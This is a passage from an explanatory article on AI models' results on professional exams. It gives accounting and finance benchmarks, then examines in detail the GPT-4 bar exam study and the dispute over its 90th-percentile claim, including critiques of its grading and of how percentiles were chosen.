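| GPT-4, zero-shot | 69.6% | 16.5 |
| GPT-4 with ten worked examples | 76.2% | 6.6 |
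| GPT-4 with examples, step-by-step reasoning and tools | 85.1% | 8.9 |

The tools included a calculator and web search. With all the additions, GPT-4 reached the researchers' pass marks in every section of all four exams. *Latest Version of ChatGPT Passed a Practice CPA Exam* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports CPA scores from 78% in Financial Accounting to 91.5% in Auditing.

The tools helped far more on CPA questions that required application than on those that tested recall. This supports Bommarito and colleagues' suspicion that calculation had been holding GPT-3.5 back. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers added reasoning, the calculator and web search together, and a search engine can find practice questions posted online with their answers.

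Financial Planning's *Which generative AI model did best on the CPA exam?* describes another comparison, in which GPT-4 came first on multiple-choice practice questions and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came a close second. The AICPA objected to the claim that AI models had passed its exam. A spokesperson pointed out that the researchers had used retired questions, that multiple choice makes up only half of the exam, and that the real exam is not scored by the percentage of correct answers. The last two objections also apply to the 57.6% result from January 2023.

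The exam has changed since then, and candidates now choose one discipline to be tested on (McDonough, *The new CPA Exam, two years in*, 2026). Models have improved much more. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) reports that most of the models tested passed mock versions of all three levels of the CFA exam, which is for investment analysts.

The best recent result on CPA questions comes from Japan. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested models on the 93 multiple-choice questions from the first stage of the country's May 2026 CPA exam, which covers financial accounting, management accounting, auditing and company law. Without a calculator or web access, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 97.1% right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 96.8%. The exam took place after every model's training cutoff, so they could not have memorized the answers.

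Across the six Japanese finance exams in the study, most errors came from missing knowledge and calculation mistakes were rare, the reverse of what Bommarito and colleagues expected from GPT-3.5. Tax was still the hardest subject. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4% on the exam for Japanese tax accountants, which consists of essays and long calculations.

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, paid 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of four accounting tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that they averaged about 37% and that most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. The study was small, but it included the human baseline that the 2023 paper lacked.

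AI models still make errors in routine bookkeeping inside accounting software. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), published by DualEntry, which sells such software, covers 101 tasks such as recording a supplier's bill or reconciling a bank balance. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 tied for the top score of 91.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 81.2%. The benchmark automatically compares most responses with a fixed reference answer, so some of the responses marked wrong may be defensible entries.

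## The GPT-4 bar exam study and what it changed

### The forecast

Bommarito and Katz ended their first paper by saying it was "quite possible" that a language model would pass the bar exam "within the next 0-18 months". They cited the history of similar problems and "anecdotal evidence" about Bloom, a family of openly available models, and GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, eleven weeks after the paper appeared. The next day, Katz, Bommarito and two new co-authors announced that GPT-4 had passed the exam.

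In the draft they released that day, Katz and colleagues gave the forecast a firmer basis. They wrote that the improvement from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-003 had "strongly suggested" a pass within 18 months, and that they had predicted it "would likely occur". The first paper's repository includes a chart of successive models, so they may well have had the trend in mind. The forecast was correct, but it was also fairly safe, since it covered a range starting at zero months and people were already sharing rumors about the next model.

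### Casetext and OpenAI

The new co-authors, Pablo Arredondo and Shang Gao, came from Casetext, a legal software company that Arredondo had co-founded. Arredondo was also a fellow at CodeX. Casetext had recently launched CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers, and now confirmed that CoCounsel ran on GPT-4, according to LawSites' *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). Half of the study's authors therefore worked for a company that stood to gain from a high score. Arredondo told Stanford Law School that GPT-4 alone was not sufficient for professional use, but that it was the first model "smart enough" to power professional products.

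OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4 and lent them a version of ChatGPT that could read longer documents. OpenAI then used the result in its launch material, which put GPT-4 in the top 10% of test-takers.

### How the team tested GPT-4

For the multiple-choice half, the team kept the first paper's ranked answers and automatic scoring. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later repeated this part for *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). By his account, the team used two prompts. Both asked for the top three answers in order, and one also asked for a justification and a legal authority. The team ran each prompt three times at each of three temperatures, for 18 runs in all.

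The GPT-4 bar exam study used the accounting study's format for open-ended tasks, in which the software sends the background material and the question as plain text and logs the response for later grading. The tasks were the essays and performance tests from the July 2022 bar exam. No researcher had yet given these to a language model.

The models wrote more detailed answers when they received one part of an essay question at a time, so the team split the questions into their parts and turned each part into a full sentence. They did the same with the performance tests, and moved the instructions to the end of the prompt, after the background documents. Human candidates get the whole task at once and have to divide their time between the parts.

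In the published version, Katz and colleagues also report that OpenAI checked every question for contamination and found none of them in GPT-4's training data. The March draft's methods section does not mention this check. The check is stronger evidence than the search-engine queries of 2022 because OpenAI could examine the training data directly, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

### The score

| Part | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 points | ChatGPT points |
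|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MBE) | 75.7% | 49.2% | 157 | 116 |
| Essays (MEE) | 4.2 out of 6 | 3.0 out of 6 | 84 | 60 |
| Performance test (MPT) | 4.2 out of 6 | 2.8 out of 6 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | | | 297 | 213 |

Pass marks in UBE states run from 260, in states such as Alabama and Minnesota, to 273 in Arizona, so a score of 297 would pass in all of them. The 297 is a more conservative estimate than the first paper's headline figure because it uses the average MBE score over all runs. The best prompt and settings would have given at least 298, the figure OpenAI published.

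The points for the written half appear to be calculated proportionally. A grade of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 70% of the 200 available points is 140. By this method, an average grade of 4, which most states treat as passing, earns 133 points, half of the 266 needed in New York. Real examiners instead scale the essay scores to have about the same average and spread as the MBE scores, which requires other candidates' grades. The 140 points are therefore an estimate, even if the grades are right.

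GPT-4's essay grades ranged from 5.0 in evidence to 3.5 in civil procedure. One evidence question tested the federal rule for expert testimony. GPT-4 covered all four of the rule's conditions, while ChatGPT missed one and then discussed a rule that was not part of the question. GPT-4's worst answers included one on how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and one on the rule against perpetuities, a notoriously difficult doctrine that limits how far into the future an owner can control property.

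The authors had expected the performance test to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays. The test is set in an invented jurisdiction, and candidates must rely on the documents supplied, even where these contradict real law. Although a model trained on real law might be expected to cite it anyway, GPT-4 mostly avoided this. In a task about annulling a marriage, it correctly found that the court could end the marriage but had no power over the couple's property in another state. ChatGPT answered that the court had power over both.

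### GPT-3.5 on a newer practice exam

The team also retested GPT-3.5, along with the older models, on a more recent NCBE practice exam. NCBE described this one as its first to mimic a full-length MBE. GPT-3.5 averaged 45.1%, and its subject scores looked quite different:

| Subject | GPT-3.5, 2022 exam | GPT-3.5, newer exam | GPT-4, newer exam | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 63% | 45.7% | 85.2% | 65% |
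| Torts | 62% | 45.7% | 64.9% | 71% |
| Civil procedure | 52% | 39.1% | 61.1% | 59% |
| Constitutional law | 49% | 45.9% | 69.4% | 72% |
| Real property | 45% | 52.9% | 79.7% | 65% |
| Contracts | 45% | 37.0% | 88.1% | 70% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 35% | 49.8% | 81.1% | 71% |
| Overall | 50% | 45.1% | 75.7% | 68% |

GPT-3.5 no longer had "passing" results in evidence and torts, and criminal law went from its worst subject to its second best. The correlation between the two sets of scores across the seven subjects is about −0.2, so a good result on the first exam did not predict a good one on the second.

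Katz and colleagues offered two explanations. One was that the 50.3% came from the best prompt and settings. They said readers should instead compare the new average with the "42-46% accuracy reported in the prior work's tables". That range does not appear in the January 2, 2023 version of the first paper or in its repository, whose tables cover only the best prompt and show about 50%. The abstract on SSRN, an archive of working papers, gives only the 50.3%.

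Whether 42–46% is the right comparison depends on which prompts GPT-3.5 received in the retest. Martínez lists two prompts for GPT-4. Both asked for a ranked top three, like the best-scoring prompt of 2022, but also told the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam, like several of the weaker ones. If GPT-3.5 received the same two prompts, neither 50% nor 42–46% is a perfect match.

The other explanation was that the exams might differ in their questions or difficulty. This is plausible, but chance alone could produce most of the changes. With about 30 questions per subject on each exam, the difference between two scores has a standard error of around 13 points. The evidence score fell by 17 points and the criminal law score rose by 15, so neither change is remarkable. Results from three practice exams, promised in the March draft, would have helped to separate a real weakness from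 an unlucky set of questions, but the published paper includes results from only one.

GPT-3.5's apparent skill at recognizing wrong answers did not reappear either. On the newer exam, the correct answer was among its top two choices about 60% of the time, averaged over the subjects. Random second choices would have given about 63%, though responses without a usable second choice could have lowered the actual figure. GPT-4's top-two accuracy was 86%, but its first choices were so often correct that random second choices would have given 84%. Katz and colleagues describe this kind of elimination as GPT-4's "particular strength".

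The ranking of the models held up much better. Text-davinci-001 scored 34.2% on the newer exam, and the three smaller models scored below the guessing rate. The models ranked in the same order as on the accounting questions, from text-davinci-003 at the top to text-ada-001 at the bottom. GPT-4's 30-point lead over GPT-3.5 is far too large to be due to the choice of questions.

### The 90th percentile

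Most people heard about the study through the claim that GPT-4's score put it in the 90th percentile of actual test-takers, which Karen Sloan reported for Reuters. Illinois Tech, Katz's university, gave the same percentile and announced that GPT-4 had scored "75 percent on the bar exam", which was its score on the multiple-choice half.

The evidence for this claim was slight. NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE. Martínez searched OpenAI's website and technical report and found the claim repeated several times without a source. The March draft by Katz and colleagues includes it in a footnote, which cites "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" and describes GPT-4's score as "approaching the 90th percentile".

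The likely source is a chart from Illinois for February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most law graduates take the bar exam in July, and many who take it in February have already failed once. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking it. On the state's chart for July 2018, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

July candidates include some repeaters as well, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking the exam for the first time. Their average MBE score is 143.8. Since states scale the essays to match the MBE, he doubled this to get an average total of 287.6. He then assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and worked out its standard deviation from New York's pass rate, using

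σ = (*x* − μ)/*z*

where *x* is the pass mark, μ is the average and *z* is the number of standard deviations between them, which follows from the share of candidates who failed. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, or at the 62nd percentile.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | MBE | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
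| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the last group, but his table of results gives the 45th. Under his assumptions, a score of 298 falls at the 45th percentile. Another of his tables lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so the figure in the abstract is probably rounded or leftover.

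The estimates for first-time candidates rest on several assumptions, and NCBE could improve on them by releasing the real distribution. The objection to the February chart doesn't depend on those estimates. People who have failed the exam before are a poor standard for an ordinary candidate, and the July chart from the same state was available.

### The essay grades

Martínez replicated the MBE score. Over 50 runs, GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, and neither the temperature nor the choice between the two original prompts made a significant difference. Larger changes to the prompt did, with GPT-4 scoring 70.9% when given only "Please answer the following question" and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and several worked examples.

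He could not check the written half in the same way, because its score depended on human judgment. Two of the study's authors, a law professor and a practicing attorney, had graded GPT-4's answers together by comparing them with "representative good answers" published by the Maryland examiners. Official graders train, use a detailed guide for each question, and first grade 30 practice essays blind to make sure they agree. The two authors reported none of this. Nobody outside Maryland's board knows what grades the good answers received, so they are a loose standard for telling a 4 from a 5.

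As a precaution, the authors debated each grade and tried to be conservative. They also asked other lawyers to grade answers, and those grades "met or exceeded" their own. The March draft calls the answers these lawyers saw "blinded samples", but the published version calls them "selected samples", so it is unclear whether the lawyers knew they were grading a machine.

GPT-4's results on other tests give some reason to suspect that the grades were generous. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an advanced high school exam in English literature, no better than GPT-3.5. Literary essays differ from legal ones, but Martínez also cites a study of law school exams by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, in which GPT-4's grades ranged from B to C−. It got the C− in criminal law, though it had answered 81% of the MBE questions on that subject correctly.

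Overly generous grading of the written half would affect GPT-4's percentiles much more than its pass. With 157 points from the MBE, GPT-4 needed only 116 from the written half to pass in Arizona, or an average grade of about 3.5. For that pass to be wrong, the graders would have had to be too generous by an average of 0.7 of a grade. Martínez accepts that the pass probably stands. But he estimates that taking nine points off the written half, about a quarter of a grade, would lower GPT-4's rank on that half from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July candidates.

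Martínez also thought the comparison with humans was uneven, because candidates work from memory while GPT-4's training on a huge body of text meant that it was effectively taking the exam "open-book". *AI and the Bar Exam*, in NCBE's magazine *The Bar Examiner*, raises a similar point by asking whether anyone with access to all the judicial expertise in the world shouldn't get every answer right.

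### The authors' reply

Reuters' *Stellar or so-so* (2023) reports that Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile when Martínez's paper first appeared. They called that figure conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. They also promised to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version.

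Neither reason answers the main objection. The July chart that puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile also predates the pandemic, so the pandemic can't justify choosing February. Stricter essay grading might mean that 297 is too low, but it doesn't affect which candidates GPT-4 should be compared with. The paper published in 2024 cites Martínez's critique and concedes that the team could not reproduce NCBE's full grading process. It keeps the score of 297 and the conclusion that GPT-4 passed.
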